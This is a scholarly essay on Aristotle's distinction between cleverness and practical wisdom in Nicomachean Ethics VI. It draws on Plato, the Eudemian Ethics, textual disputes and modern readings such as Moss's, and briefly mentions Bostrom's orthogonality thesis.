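# Cleverness and Practical Wisdom: Aristotle on Skill Without Good Ends, and the Comparison with AI

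## What Aristotle says about cleverness and practical wisdom

In his writings on ethics, Aristotle distinguished cleverness (*deinotes*) from practical wisdom (*phronesis*, sometimes translated as "prudence"). Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, good or bad. Practical wisdom is the intellectual virtue of deliberating and acting well about what is good for a human life. Aristotle held that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good, so even a very clever swindler lacks it. The distinction can be compared with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis about artificial intelligence, the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

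### The treatise and its terms

Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom near the end of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The same book also belongs to his other treatise on ethics, the *Eudemian Ethics*. The two treatises are named after their first editors, Aristotle's son Nicomachus and his pupil Eudemus (Anthony Kenny's edition of *The Eudemian Ethics*, 2011). Scholars call the books they share the "common books", and Baker (2024), in *Nicomachean Revision in the 'Common Books'*, uses Book VI to study how the Nicomachean version came to differ. Several nineteenth-century scholars thought that Eudemus wrote Book VI, but Greenwood (1909), in *Aristotle Nicomachean Ethics Book Six*, found their arguments inadequate and kept Aristotle as the author. Scholars cite the text by the pages, columns and lines of Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century edition, so 1144a6 means the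 sixth line of the left-hand column of page 1144.

Aristotle opens the Nicomachean Ethics by remarking that every craft, inquiry and action seems to aim at some good, which is its end. The end of medicine is health, the end of shipbuilding is a ship, and the end of strategy is victory. People want many ends only for the sake of further ones, but they want a final end for its own sake. Deliberating means working out how to reach an end. Nobody deliberates about what cannot be otherwise or about what he has no power to do. Deliberation also takes time, and Aristotle reports that people say one should deliberate slowly and carry out the result quickly.

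Deliberation ends in a decision (*prohairesis*), which is a desire to do a particular thing, formed by working out how to reach an end. A decision therefore involves both reasoning and desire. For a decision to be good, Aristotle says, the reasoning must be true, the desire must be right, and the desire must be for what the reasoning affirms. He adds that thought moves us to act only when it aims at an end.

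A virtue of character, such as justice or courage, is a settled good condition of desire and feeling. People acquire it by habituation, doing just or brave things until they want to do them. Aristotle classes virtues as states (*hexeis*), which he contrasts with capacities (*dunameis*) at the start of Book V. A person can use the same capacity for opposite results, while a state disposes its owner towards one of them. A doctor's training, for example, equips her to cure or to poison, whereas health, Aristotle's own example of a state, produces only healthy movements.

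Aristotle explains practical wisdom by considering the people we credit with it, who deliberate well about living well as a whole and not just about health or strength. His example is the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, which is why Aristotle thinks young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise.

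### What practical wisdom is for

In chapter 12 Aristotle raises the puzzle that practical wisdom seems useless. *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, a paper on this chapter, uses the word "healthy" to explain the ambiguity that the puzzle depends on. People call a brisk walk healthy because it produces health, and a complexion healthy because it comes from health. If practical wisdom is knowledge of what comes from a good character, the just and noble things that good people do, then having it makes nobody readier to do them, just as knowing what a healthy complexion looks like doesn't give anyone one. If it is instead knowledge of how to become good, then good people don't need it, and everyone else could take advice from someone who has it, as patients obey doctors without studying medicine.

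Aristotle first replies that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the virtue of one part of the soul. He adds that it does contribute to happiness. It does so by being part of happiness, the way health makes a person healthy, rather than from outside, the way medicine produces health.

Aristotle's long reply to the puzzle begins at 1144a6. He says that a human being does the work of a human being well only with both virtue of character and practical wisdom, since virtue makes the target right and practical wisdom makes the things that lead to it right. Scholars disagree about whether this leaves reason any part in setting the end. The division of labour does not solve the puzzle by itself. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* points out that if wisdom only supplied good means, a well-meaning person could still get them from an adviser.

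Aristotle seems to see this, because he says that he must start a little further back. He says people can do just things without being just if they obey the law unwillingly, act rightly in ignorance, or have some motive other than the act itself. To act as a good person does, one must do the thing from decision and for its own sake. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* illustrates the difference with two cases. A beginner who copies a golfer badly but holes the ball by luck has done as well as the golfer by the standards of golf. But someone who perfectly mimics the Spanish spoken at the next table has not spoken Spanish, because the sounds express no knowledge of the language. On this reading, good action is like speaking a language, so someone who follows a wise friend's instructions may do all the right things without acting well.

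Aristotle's reply works only for readers who accept that acting well has value beyond its results. Someone who cares only about outcomes will say the beginner succeeded, because the ball is in the hole. Aristotle is concerned with the life of the person who acts, and early in Book VI he says that acting well is itself the end of action, unlike production.

### A capacity for hitting any target

At 1144a20 Aristotle says that virtue makes the decision right, but that doing the things that naturally serve the decision belongs to another capacity. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* takes this to be about carrying out decisions, and gives the example of a woman who decides to help her proud brother, who has lost his job. She still has to work out nearly everything about how to do it, including whether to raise the matter at his house or over lunch, which words to avoid, and how to respond when he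 first refuses. Someone who made the same decision but had no feel for these things would carry it out badly.

Aristotle then defines cleverness as the capacity to do the things that lead towards a target one has set oneself, and to hit it. For the last word, the manuscripts have "them" where Ross's translation has "it". Greenwood keeps "them" and takes the phrase to mean discovering the means, so that cleverness covers finding the means as well as carrying them out. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* also keeps "them", but takes the phrase to mean succeeding in carrying the means out, and confines cleverness to that stage. This narrower reading is right that doing comes first in the definition, but it is harder to reconcile with other passages. Aristotle puts cleverness in the part of the soul that forms opinions, and in Book VII he says that cleverness and practical wisdom are close in their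 reasoning. A capacity that involved no reasoning could hardly be close to practical wisdom in that respect, so it seems safer to let cleverness cover both stages.

For example, two equally trained and observant financial advisers each manage an elderly widow's savings. The loyal adviser wants her to be secure for the rest of her life. He notices that most of her money is in one company's shares, so he moves it in stages into safer holdings and keeps two years of her expenses in cash. Because she tires quickly, he explains each change on a separate short visit, and he asks her daughter to read the statements. The thieving adviser wants the money for himself. He notices the same concentration of shares and uses it to frighten her into selling. He brings the important papers at the end of a long afternoon, when she is tired, and has the statements sent to another address so that her daughter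 won't see them. Neither adviser is mistaken about markets, the law or the widow. Both are clever by Aristotle's definition, because each does what leads to his target and hits it.

Aristotle says that cleverness deserves praise if its target is noble, but is *panourgia*, or unscrupulousness, if its target is bad. English translators have also rendered *panourgia* as "smartness", "villainy" and "knavery". The loyal adviser and the thieving one have the same capacity, and only their targets determine whether it deserves praise or blame.

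Editors disagree about the next sentence, at 1144a27–28. In the manuscripts it reads: this is why we say that the wise are clever and unscrupulous. This is startling because Aristotle has tied unscrupulousness to a bad target just one line earlier. Greenwood records that Klein, Ramsauer and Susemihl therefore added a second "the" to the Greek, so that we call both the wise and the unscrupulous clever. Two English versions published online, both titled *Book 6*, follow this reading. One, a modernised text, has "prudent people and ruthless people", and the other applies "clever" to both the prudent man and the villain. Greenwood thought the extra word hard to supply and preferred to swap two words, so that we call clever people wise or unscrupulous, as the case may be. He argued against keeping the manuscript text because "we say" introduces an opinion Aristotle shares, and Aristotle cannot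 share the opinion that the wise are unscrupulous when he has just drawn a distinction that rules it out.

There is some case for the manuscript wording. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* keeps it, noting that *deinotes* was not a compliment in Athens. A litigant in a speech by Antiphon, for example, asks that anything he puts well be credited to truthfulness and not to cleverness. Aristotle might then be reporting how people talk when they see only how effective the wise are, and so describe them in the words they would use for rogues. But Greenwood's point about "we say" still counts against this reading, and adding "the" gives the sense that best fits the line before. The choice makes little difference to the doctrine, since the definition of cleverness is the same on every reading and Aristotle immediately goes on to say that practical wisdom is not this capacity but does not exist without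 it.

For Aristotle, then, practical wisdom requires cleverness, but cleverness is not enough. An adviser who wishes the widow well but loses her savings through incompetence is not practically wise, however kind he may be. The loyal adviser is not wise merely because he is clever, since the thieving adviser is clever too. Cleverness is a capacity, which leaves open how its owner will use it. Wisdom is a state, so something besides the capacity must have settled how the wise person will use it.

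### Why nobody can be wise without being good

Aristotle calls cleverness an "eye of the soul", and says that this eye does not acquire the state of practical wisdom without virtue (1144a29–b1). His argument is short, and it leaves one premise unstated. Set out in full it runs:

1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise of the form "since the end, the best thing, is such and such".
2. A practically wise person reasons from a true premise of this form.
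3. The true premise appears only to a good person, because wickedness distorts us and deceives us about the starting points of action.
4. Therefore nobody can be practically wise without being good.

Premise 1 describes a form that any reasoning about action can have, as Aristotle acknowledges when he says that the end may, for the sake of argument, be anything we please. The thieving adviser's reasoning has this form: "Since the best thing is that her money should become mine, and since she signs what I put before her when she is tired, I shall bring the papers late." Aristotle leaves premise 2 unstated, but he supports it in chapter 5, where he defines practical wisdom as a true and reasoned state concerned with human goods. Premise 2 assumes that there is a truth about what is best for a human being. Someone who thinks that ends are neither true nor false will reject it, and can then recognize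 only cleverness and other people's approval or disapproval of its ends.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Aristotle supports it with a claim he had already made in chapter 5, that pleasure and pain corrupt judgements about what to do, though not every kind of judgement. Self-indulgence does not stop anyone from seeing that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, but a person ruined by pleasure or pain no longer sees that he ought to choose things for the sake of the right end. On this account, temperance protects practical wisdom by protecting the judgement it starts from. This is plausible as a description of how people often go wrong, but it is incomplete as a proof, because Aristotle does not here rule out a person who sees quite well what is best and does not care. Whether his psychology of vice has room for such a person is a separate question.

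Also, even if wickedness always blinded people, that would not establish the premise that "only the good person sees it", because many people are neither good nor wicked. Aristotle says in Book VII that the starting point survives in incontinent people, who act against their own decision because of appetite or feeling. So it seems to appear to some people who are not good.

*Reason in Action in Aristotle* answers that people without practical wisdom can have a good aim, but that the wise person grasps it in a special way. The paper borrows the Aristotle scholar Sarah Broadie's distinction between the end that guides a particular action and the more general end that makes it the kind of action it is. A man may aim to help his brother, which is the right guiding end, but do so to avoid public disgrace, which is the wrong reason for having that end. Similarly, suppose a frightened adviser protects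 the widow's savings only because auditors inspect his accounts. Day to day, he has the same aim as the loyal adviser. But he attends to what an auditor would notice, and he has no reason to look for a danger to the widow that leaves no trace in the files. If "appears" in premise 3 means grasping the end as good, in a way that can guide one's deliberation and conduct throughout, then the end does not appear to the frightened adviser, and the premise becomes easier to believe. It also becomes more demanding, because correct opinions about what is best are no longer enough.

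### Correct calculation towards a great evil

Aristotle had prepared for this in chapter 9, where he asks what it is to deliberate well. He says it must be a kind of correctness, but "correctness" has several senses. An incontinent or bad person will reach by calculation the goal he sets himself. He will then have deliberated correctly, but "he will have got for himself a great evil" (1142b17–22). Having deliberated well is supposed to be a good thing, so it requires more than this kind of correctness.

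By evil, Aristotle here means harm to the person who calculates, not harm to the victim. On this account, the thieving adviser has done himself great harm by getting what he wanted.

In Ross's translation the bad man succeeds "if he is clever", which would make the passage a direct comment on cleverness, but those words rest on a disputed reading in the Greek text. Greenwood prints a text without them, in which the bad man reaches the conclusion it was his task to discover, and Greenwood argues that this makes good enough sense. The link with chapter 12 holds with or without the words, because in both versions Aristotle admits that calculation can be correct when its goal is bad.

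Aristotle adds that deliberation is also not good if it reaches the right action through a false step in the reasoning, or if it takes too long. He distinguishes deliberating well toward a particular end from deliberating well without qualification, which aims at the end without qualification. The planning of a successful theft meets the tests of valid steps and good timing, but it fails the requirement that deliberation tend to attain something good.

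Aristotle returns to the incontinent person in Book VII (1152a6–14), where he explains why nobody can be both practically wise and incontinent. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* sets out his two reasons, which are that the wise person is also good in character and that practical wisdom consists in both knowing and acting on what one knows. A clever person, however, can be incontinent. Aristotle thinks this explains why people sometimes suppose that someone can be practically wise and incontinent, because they mistake that person's cleverness for wisdom. He says that cleverness and practical wisdom are close in their reasoning but differ in decision.

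*Reason in Action in Aristotle* offers two compatible explanations of how someone good at hitting targets can fail to do what he has decided to do. A clever person may be excellent at executing decisions for as long as he holds them, but give them up too easily. Or he may use his skill to get something he has an appetite for but has decided against, as when a man decides not to sleep with another's wife and then arranges the affair with great ingenuity. The second explanation fits chapter 9 well, since Aristotle says there that the incontinent person can calculate successfully. Suppose an adviser has sincerely decided to protect the widow but, under pressure of debt, borrows from her account and hides the gap with perfect bookkeeping. He is incontinent and clever in this second way.

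### Natural virtue and the strong body without sight

Having argued that wisdom needs goodness, Aristotle argues in chapter 13 that goodness also needs wisdom. He says that natural virtue is related to virtue in the strict sense as cleverness is to practical wisdom, in that the two are alike but not the same. Natural virtue is an inborn good tendency. Some people are brave, fair-minded or moderate from birth, and Aristotle thinks children and animals have such tendencies too. Without understanding, these tendencies do harm, just as a strong body moving without sight falls heavily because of its strength. A naturally generous adviser who lacked judgement might lend the widow's money to everyone with a sad story.

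When a person gains understanding, their conduct changes, and the tendency, though still like what it was, becomes virtue in the strict sense. Greenwood extends the comparison, arguing that just as a blind man's bodily strength does not change when he recovers his sight, the moral quality stays the same in itself and becomes part of a better whole. This may understate the change. Aristotle says that full virtue involves right reason and does not merely accord with it, which suggests that understanding is part of the virtue rather than only a guide to it. He uses the same point to correct Socrates, who was right that the virtues do not exist without practical wisdom but wrong to think that they are forms of it.

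If full virtue and practical wisdom each require the other, nobody could acquire either one first. The analogy suggests how Aristotle avoids this difficulty. People begin with natural tendencies and some cleverness, neither of which requires the other, and upbringing and experience turn these into virtue and wisdom together. Natural virtues can come singly, so a man may be born brave but not fair-minded. But Aristotle concludes that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues of character, which many readers have found hard to accept. Greenwood tries to soften this claim by allowing that a person may have wisdom and the virtues in small amounts, provided they are in balance, while a man with one or two very strong tendencies may have no real virtue.

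In the analogy, natural virtue without wisdom does harm in a different way from cleverness without virtue. Natural virtue without wisdom is like a strong body that cannot see, and it does harm by stumbling, which its owner did not intend. Cleverness without virtue is like an eye that sees well but is turned towards the wrong object, so the harm the thieving adviser does is not an accident. Plato, Aristotle's teacher, had already remarked on how sharply the clever rogue sees.

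## Whether knowledge of how to act can be put to bad use

The thieving adviser misuses what he knows about markets and about the widow. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, thought that nobody could misuse knowledge of how to live. If virtue is that knowledge, then whoever has it lives well, and the adviser must be ignorant of something, however sharp he seems. Aristotle accepts much of this, and he makes several of his claims about practical wisdom in reply to the rest.

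### The Socratic case

In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates argues that things commonly counted as good, such as money, health and strength, harm anyone who uses them wrongly, and that a fool gets into worse trouble with a fortune than without one. Aristotle agrees in *Eudemian Ethics Book 8* (trans. H. Rackham, 1981), where he says that honour and wealth may harm a foolish or unjust man, who gains no more from them than an invalid gains from a healthy man's diet.

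Something must therefore direct the use of these goods, and Socrates says that it is knowledge. Could someone misuse that knowledge too? A doctor can misuse medicine because medical skill doesn't cover whether it would be good to cure this patient now. She can get that question wrong while getting everything medical right. Knowledge of how to live does cover that question. Anyone who got it wrong would be mistaken about how to live, and so would lack that knowledge.

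That leaves the person who knows what is best but does something else out of anger or temptation. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that there are such people. As Anthony Kenny explains in his notes to Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* (2011), Socrates holds that nobody can act against his own judgement of what is best to do, so any wrong choice rests on a false belief. Near pleasures look larger than distant ones, as near objects do, and the man who gives in has measured them badly. The whole case is then:

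1. Everyone wants to live well.
2. Whoever knows how to live knows, in each situation, which action serves that aim.
3. No appetite or feeling makes a person act against such knowledge.
4. Therefore whoever has the knowledge acts on it and never uses it badly.

Premise 2 is close to a definition. Premises 1 and 3 are about desire, and without them the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Good guards make good thieves

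Plato raises the main difficulty in Book I of the *Republic* (333e–334b), where Polemarchus defends the view that justice means helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates treats justice as a craft and asks what the just man is useful for, and Polemarchus is eventually left with the answer that he is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates points out that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and that whoever can protect people from a disease is best placed to give it to them unnoticed. So if the just man is clever at guarding money, he is also clever at stealing it. The Greek adjective for "clever" here is *deinos*, from which Aristotle's *deinotes* comes. Socrates concludes that the just man is a kind of thief, and Polemarchus no longer knows what he meant. But the conclusion goes further than the examples allow, because they show only that a good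 guard could steal.

Plato develops the difficulty in the *Hippias Minor*, or *Lesser Hippias* in Benjamin Jowett's translation (Project Gutenberg, 2008). Some scholars have doubted that Plato wrote it. Jowett thought on balance that he did, partly because the attribution goes back to Aristotle and his school. In the dialogue, Hippias, a sophist who travels and teaches for fees, maintains that Achilles was a better man than Odysseus because Achilles was truthful and Odysseus was a liar.

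Socrates asks who would be best at lying about three times seven hundred. An ignorant man who wanted to give a false answer might hit on 2,100 by accident, and only a good arithmetician can be relied on to get it wrong every time. The person best able to lie about sums is therefore also the person best able to tell the truth about them. Hippias protests that when Achilles spoke falsely he at least didn't mean to. Socrates then moves from lying to wrongdoing in general:

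1. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't help it, and the same holds for wrestlers who fall, archers who miss and doctors who do harm.
2. Justice is a power of the soul, or knowledge, or both.
3. So the soul with more power and knowledge is more just, and better.
4. When the better soul does wrong it does so on purpose, while the worse soul does wrong because it can't help it.
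5. A good man is a man with a good soul.
6. Therefore the man who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he cannot agree with himself either.

The comparison with craft supports step 2. We rank runners and archers by what they can do, and an archer who can miss at will can also hit. Once Socrates has classed justice as a power or a kind of knowledge, he can rank souls by ability too. He also prepares for this by asking whether Hippias would rather have feet that limp on purpose or feet that can't help limping, and he asks similar questions about eyes, rudders and horses. Hippias sensibly prefers the ones that go wrong only on purpose, because their owner can then decide to walk, see, steer or ride properly. But a soul has no separate owner who might put it to better use, so if it does wrong on purpose, the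 choice itself is already wrong.

Aristotle makes a related criticism in Book V of the *Metaphysics* (1025a2–13). In Socrates's example, the man who limps on purpose is only imitating a lame man. If he deliberately made himself lame, he would perhaps be worse off than someone lame by accident, and Aristotle thinks the same is true of character. He also rejects the first half of the argument because it counts anyone who *can* deceive as a false man, whereas he thinks a false man is one who readily chooses falsehood for its own sake.

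Socrates can avoid the paradox because he adds the words "if there be such a man". If everyone wants to live well and knowledge always prevails, no such man exists and the paradox applies to nobody. Jowett could not decide whether the author meant to assert the Socratic doctrine or to overthrow it. Avoiding the paradox this way depends on premises about desire, since being good at arithmetic doesn't make anyone want to give true answers. If knowledge of justice is different, then either it comes with a desire or everyone already had the desire.

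### Plato's clever rogue

In Book VII of the *Republic* (518d–519b), Plato describes bad people who think well. He has just compared education to turning someone round in a cave to face the light. The learner can already see but is looking the wrong way, so the teacher does not have to put sight into blind eyes. Plato then contrasts the power of thought with the other so-called virtues of the soul, which habit and exercise can implant as they do bodily qualities. He considers thought more divine and says that it never loses its strength, but becomes useful or harmful depending on which way the soul has turned.

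Plato's evidence is the clever rogue, whose keen sight serves vice, so the more sharply he sees, the more harm he does. Plato blames the pleasures of eating and the like, which hang on the soul like lead weights and pull its gaze downwards. If someone had cut these weights away in childhood, the rogue would have used the same power to see the truth just as sharply.

This differs greatly from the *Protagoras*, because the rogue's trouble is the direction of his soul, which better measurement cannot cure. Aristotle keeps much of this account. He also speaks of an eye of the soul that good and bad people share, and he agrees that pleasure distorts it and that habit produces the virtues of character. But he changes the name of the power that can turn either way. Plato's word for it is a form of *phronein*, "to think" or "to be wise", the verb behind *phronesis*. Aristotle calls it cleverness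 and reserves *phronesis* for the condition of someone in whom it has already turned the right way. To turn it the right way, Plato has his future rulers study mathematics for years and then the good itself, whereas Aristotle relies on upbringing and experience of human affairs.

### What settles the use of a capacity

Aristotle explains why the same skill can produce opposite results in *Metaphysics* IX (Theta), chapter 2. He divides capacities into those that involve reason and those that do not. Heat, which does not involve reason, can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease because whoever understands what health is also understands what its absence is. He adds that medicine is knowledge of health in its own right and of disease only by way of health.

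In chapter 5, Aristotle concludes that when someone is able to produce opposite results, something besides that ability, namely desire or decision, determines which one she produces (1048a10–11). When fire meets dry wood and nothing interferes, it must burn the wood, but a doctor who meets a patient need not do anything. If her capacity worked as fire does, she would cure and sicken him at the same time, since she is able to do both.

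Two advisers can be equally able, with only their desires determining which of them will rob a widow. Ranking souls by ability misses this difference. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle groups the sciences with capacities rather than states. If virtue were a science, it would therefore need a separate desire to point it in the right direction, but virtue is a state of desire and so already has a direction.

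In Book VI (1140b21–24), Aristotle says that in a craft the person who errs willingly is preferable to the one who errs unwillingly, but that in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, the person who errs willingly is worse. A piano teacher who plays a wrong note so that her pupil can hear the fault gives us no reason to doubt her playing. But a judge who knowingly convicts an innocent man cannot show that he is just by pointing out that he knew the right verdict. Aristotle concludes that practical wisdom is a virtue and not a craft.

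Aristotle doesn't say in this passage why deliberate error should count against the wise, but his view that wisdom concerns living well as a whole suggests an explanation. The piano teacher's reason for playing the wrong note comes from outside piano playing. Suppose a father deliberately makes a bad purchase to teach his son about money. If the lesson is worth the price, the purchase is sensible overall, and a wise person would make it. A wise judgment about how to act should already take every good reason into account, so only bad reasons are left for departing from it, and we blame people who act on those. This is very close to the Socratic point that there is no higher question than how to live. Aristotle adds that someone who knows how to live might still act against that knowledge because of what he wants.

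### Can anything divert wisdom?

In Book VIII, chapter 1 of the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle asks directly whether anyone can misuse wisdom. Bogoiu, in *Aristotle's Treatment of φρόνησις in Eudemian Ethics, VIII, 1 (1246b.4-1246b.36)*, calls the Greek text "highly corrupted". Translators differ at several points, but the outline is fairly clear.

Aristotle begins with the example of an eye, which a person can use to see or can twist so that one thing looks like two. Both are uses of the eye as an eye, unlike selling it or eating it. A person can misuse knowledge in the same way, for example by deliberately misspelling a word they know how to spell. In *Book VIII* (2012), the Cambridge translation of the passage, Aristotle describes this as using one's knowledge "as ignorance" and compares it to dancing girls who use their feet as hands and their hands as feet.

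If the virtues were forms of knowledge, a person could do unjust things out of justice, just as a good speller can use knowledge of spelling to misspell a word on purpose. Aristotle thinks this is impossible and concludes that the virtues are not forms of knowledge. He considers the reply that the speller isn't really ignorant and only does what an ignorant person would do, but he answers that nobody does even the acts of an unjust person out of justice. The argument is brief. A Socratic would answer that knowledge of justice is the one kind of knowledge nobody misuses, because nobody wants to, and Aristotle needs his account of desire to respond.

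If wisdom is knowledge, then someone could act foolishly out of wisdom. But Aristotle says that when people misuse an ordinary kind of knowledge, some superior knowledge is responsible, as when a music teacher's knowledge of teaching leads her to play a wrong note. No knowledge is superior to wisdom, so none could lead someone to misuse it. Virtue of character could not do so either, because wisdom makes use of virtue. Kenny is surprised that Aristotle ranks wisdom above virtue, since he elsewhere treats the two as partners. Kenny thinks the paradoxes that follow arise only from this ranking.

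Appetite is the last candidate for what could put wisdom to bad use. Some people say that an incontinent man keeps his intelligence while his appetites are bad, and perhaps a strong enough appetite could corrupt his reasoning. The manuscripts here contain a run of disconnected letters, which the Oxford editors tried to rebuild into words and Kenny leaves out, but Aristotle's reply is still readable. If bad appetite could turn wisdom into folly, then good appetite should be able to turn folly into wisdom, and people would act wisely out of ignorance, which he finds absurd. Temperance can't give medical knowledge to someone who has none, even though intemperance can spoil a doctor's use of medicine.

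The medical example rather weakens the argument it is meant to support, because vice can spoil medical knowledge although temperance cannot supply it. Vice might spoil wisdom in the same one-sided way, and Aristotle says only that it would be strange for virtue to have less power than vice. His argument that nothing stands above wisdom is better, but it rules out only diversion by some other knowledge, not by appetite.

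Aristotle concludes that wisdom and the good condition of the non-rational part of the soul, the part that has appetites and feelings, go together. In Rackham's version, but not Kenny's, he adds that the strange mixtures he has been describing belong to a different person, which would mean that the man whose appetite overturns his reasoning was never wise. In both versions, he says Socrates was right that nothing is stronger than wisdom but wrong to call it a science, because it is a virtue and a different kind of cognition. Just before this, he remarks that the just man can do whatever the unjust man can, so an inability to cheat is not what makes the just man safe.

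Wolt (2022), in *Phronêsis and Kalokagathia in Eudemian Ethics VIII.3*, argues that the *Nicomachean Ethics* has a broader conception of practical wisdom than the *Eudemian Ethics*. If he is right, the practical wisdom that nothing can divert to bad use in the Eudemian chapter may include less than Nicomachean practical wisdom.

### An explanation or a name

One might object that Aristotle makes it true by definition that practical wisdom cannot be put to bad use. Suppose a cutler called a knife "faithful" only until someone was stabbed with it. No faithful knife would ever be a murder weapon, but we would learn nothing about knives from this, because any knife would lose the label as soon as someone misused it.

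The complaint fails against justice. If a just person has a settled desire to do just things, she already has the desire that a capacity needs before it can operate, so we can say something about how she will act next week. The cutler has no comparable basis for a prediction. Health is similar to justice because it is a condition of the body, and calling someone healthy does more than record that she hasn't limped so far.

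Practical wisdom is a harder case because Aristotle calls it a virtue of thought, and it isn't obvious why thinking well should bring good desires with it. If a wise person is just a clever person who also has a good character, then a thief could have the same reasoning and misuse it, and Aristotle has only reserved the word "wisdom" for good people. He needs the claim from Book VI, chapter 12 that the true end appears only to a good person. If that is right, the thief doesn't see the true end and so lacks part of what the wise person knows.

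Suppose that the loyal adviser, after twenty years, begins to steal. He still knows that the widow tires in the afternoon and doesn't like to ask the same question twice. Aristotle would say that he has lost his wisdom, not that he is misusing it. Whether this is more than the cutler's trick depends on what else has changed. If he sees as clearly as ever why her security matters and has merely stopped caring, he has lost only the title. But if he used to see her tiredness as a reason to come back in the morning and now sees it only as an opportunity, he has lost a way of seeing her situation, and what he has left is cleverness. Aristotle's view requires the second description to be true of everyone who goes bad in this way. That is a large claim about human psychology, and neither the *Metaphysics* nor the Eudemian chapter establishes it. Aristotle's readers also disagree about whether seeing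 the end in the right way depends on character or on reason.

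## The view that character sets the end and reason finds the means

On the Humean reading of Aristotle, a person's character sets the end and reason works out only what promotes it. If this is right, the loyal adviser who turned thief after twenty years now wants something different, but he reasons about how to get it as well as he ever did.

According to Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, the reading probably began with Julius Walter in 1874, and Eduard Zeller later expanded it. Zeller wrote that practical wisdom has its natural basis in the sharpness of mind with which we find and apply means to a given end. This sharpness is very nearly what Aristotle defines as cleverness. Hämäläinen knows of no recent scholar who held the view before Jessica Moss, although Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action*, cites a defence by Fortenbaugh from 1964. Moss revived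 it in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and in her book *Aristotle on the Apparent Good* (2012). She thinks Aristotle meant what he wrote in several passages where other readers suppose he put his view badly. Terence Irwin, for instance, calls these statements "at least misleading".

### The passages

Aristotle's best-known statement of this view is in Book VI, where he makes virtue responsible for the target and practical wisdom responsible for the things that lead to it (1144a7–9). At the end of the book he says again that a decision needs both, because, in Moss's translation, virtue "makes us do the end" and wisdom makes us do the things towards it (1145a5–7). Sapkota (2016), in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, questions this translation. Greek often leaves out the verb "to be", so Aristotle may mean that virtue *is* the end.

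In Book III (1112b11–16) Aristotle says that we deliberate about what leads to our ends and not about the ends. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end as settled and ask how to reach it. But a doctor can ask whether to heal a particular patient if she is thinking about what healing is for, because she is then treating healing as a means to something further. So only a final end would be excluded from all deliberation.

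In Book VII (1151a15–19) Aristotle compares ends with the starting points of mathematics. Reasoning does not teach us the starting points in either case, he says, and in action it is virtue, natural or habituated, that teaches right opinion about them. He argues for this in the *Eudemian Ethics* (II.11, 1227b22–36):

1. If a goal is correct, either virtue or reasoning is the cause of its being correct.
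2. No reasoning arrives at the goal, because reasoning about action has to assume it, as a theoretical science assumes its hypotheses.
3. Therefore virtue is the cause of the goal's being correct.

Step 2 excludes inference, but some intellectualist readers reply that the intellect can grasp an end without inferring it. This is still the best text for the Humean reading, because Aristotle asks almost exactly the question modern scholars dispute and answers that virtue produces the goal.

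The line at 1144a7–9 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* points out that assigning two things different roles doesn't mean that each performs its role alone. A neurologist can say that the amygdala regulates fear and the hypothalamus regulates hunger, and still think that each depends on the other. A few lines later Aristotle uses the same grammatical form to say that virtue makes the decision right, and he can't mean virtue alone, because decisions come from deliberating. Sapkota adds that Aristotle is imagining someone who is already good and asking whether that person would still need wisdom. In the next chapter he denies that anyone is good in the strict sense without wisdom, so he may be separating virtue from wisdom only for the sake of the question. Neither point affects the Eudemian argument, where Aristotle is not answering that question.

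### How habit makes an end look good

Moss needs to explain how a state of desire and feeling can supply an end, because Aristotle says that virtue teaches right *opinion*, and having an opinion sounds like thinking.

Her explanation begins with perception. In Aristotle's view, animals have no reason, but they perceive things as pleasant or painful and pursue or avoid them accordingly. Bermúdez gives the example of taste, which guides an animal to its food. Perceiving something as good in this sense only means that it strikes the animal as worth pursuing, so the animal needs no concept of goodness. Aristotle also credits most animals with *phantasia*, usually translated "imagination", which lets them experience things they perceived earlier that are no longer present. In the *Eudemian Ethics* (1235b26–29) he calls the pleasant an apparent good. It can appear good even to people who do not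 believe that it is, because *phantasia* and belief belong to different parts of the soul. A man on a diet may be quite sure that he shouldn't have the cake, and it may still look just as good to him.

Nature largely fixes what other animals enjoy, whereas people can come to enjoy what they repeatedly do. Suppose an apprentice adviser's employer makes her go through every statement with her clients, line by line. At first she finds it tedious, but after a year she has begun to like the moment when a worried client understands where his money is. When a new client arrives, she imagines the long explanation with some pleasure, and over time her memories of these meetings merge into a general picture of honest dealing as a good way to work. On Moss's account, all this happens without reason having to judge that honest dealing is good. Intellect then "steps in", in Moss's words, by assenting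 to the appearance and giving it a concept. The apprentice now has the opinion that honest dealing is good, and she can deliberate from it. According to Aristotle, *nous*, the intellect's direct grasp of first principles, supplies the starting points of reasoning in science, and Moss thinks that character supplies them in action.

The same process explains how people go wrong. Someone who has often cheated and enjoyed it will imagine the next fraud with pleasure, and honest dealing will seem to him a waste of time. Moss can therefore explain why wickedness deceives us about the starting points of action, which Aristotle only asserts in Book VI.

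Hämäläinen tests the account on the case of a soldier who fights to the death. It implies that the brave soldier must find his last stand attractive when he imagines it. A soldier without his training might agree that the stand would be best for the city and still run, because the thought of it gives him too little pleasure. This seems strained, since death and wounds are not pleasant to think about, and Aristotle says in Book III that exercising courage is not pleasant except so far as it attains its end. Moss could perhaps use that exception to defend the account.

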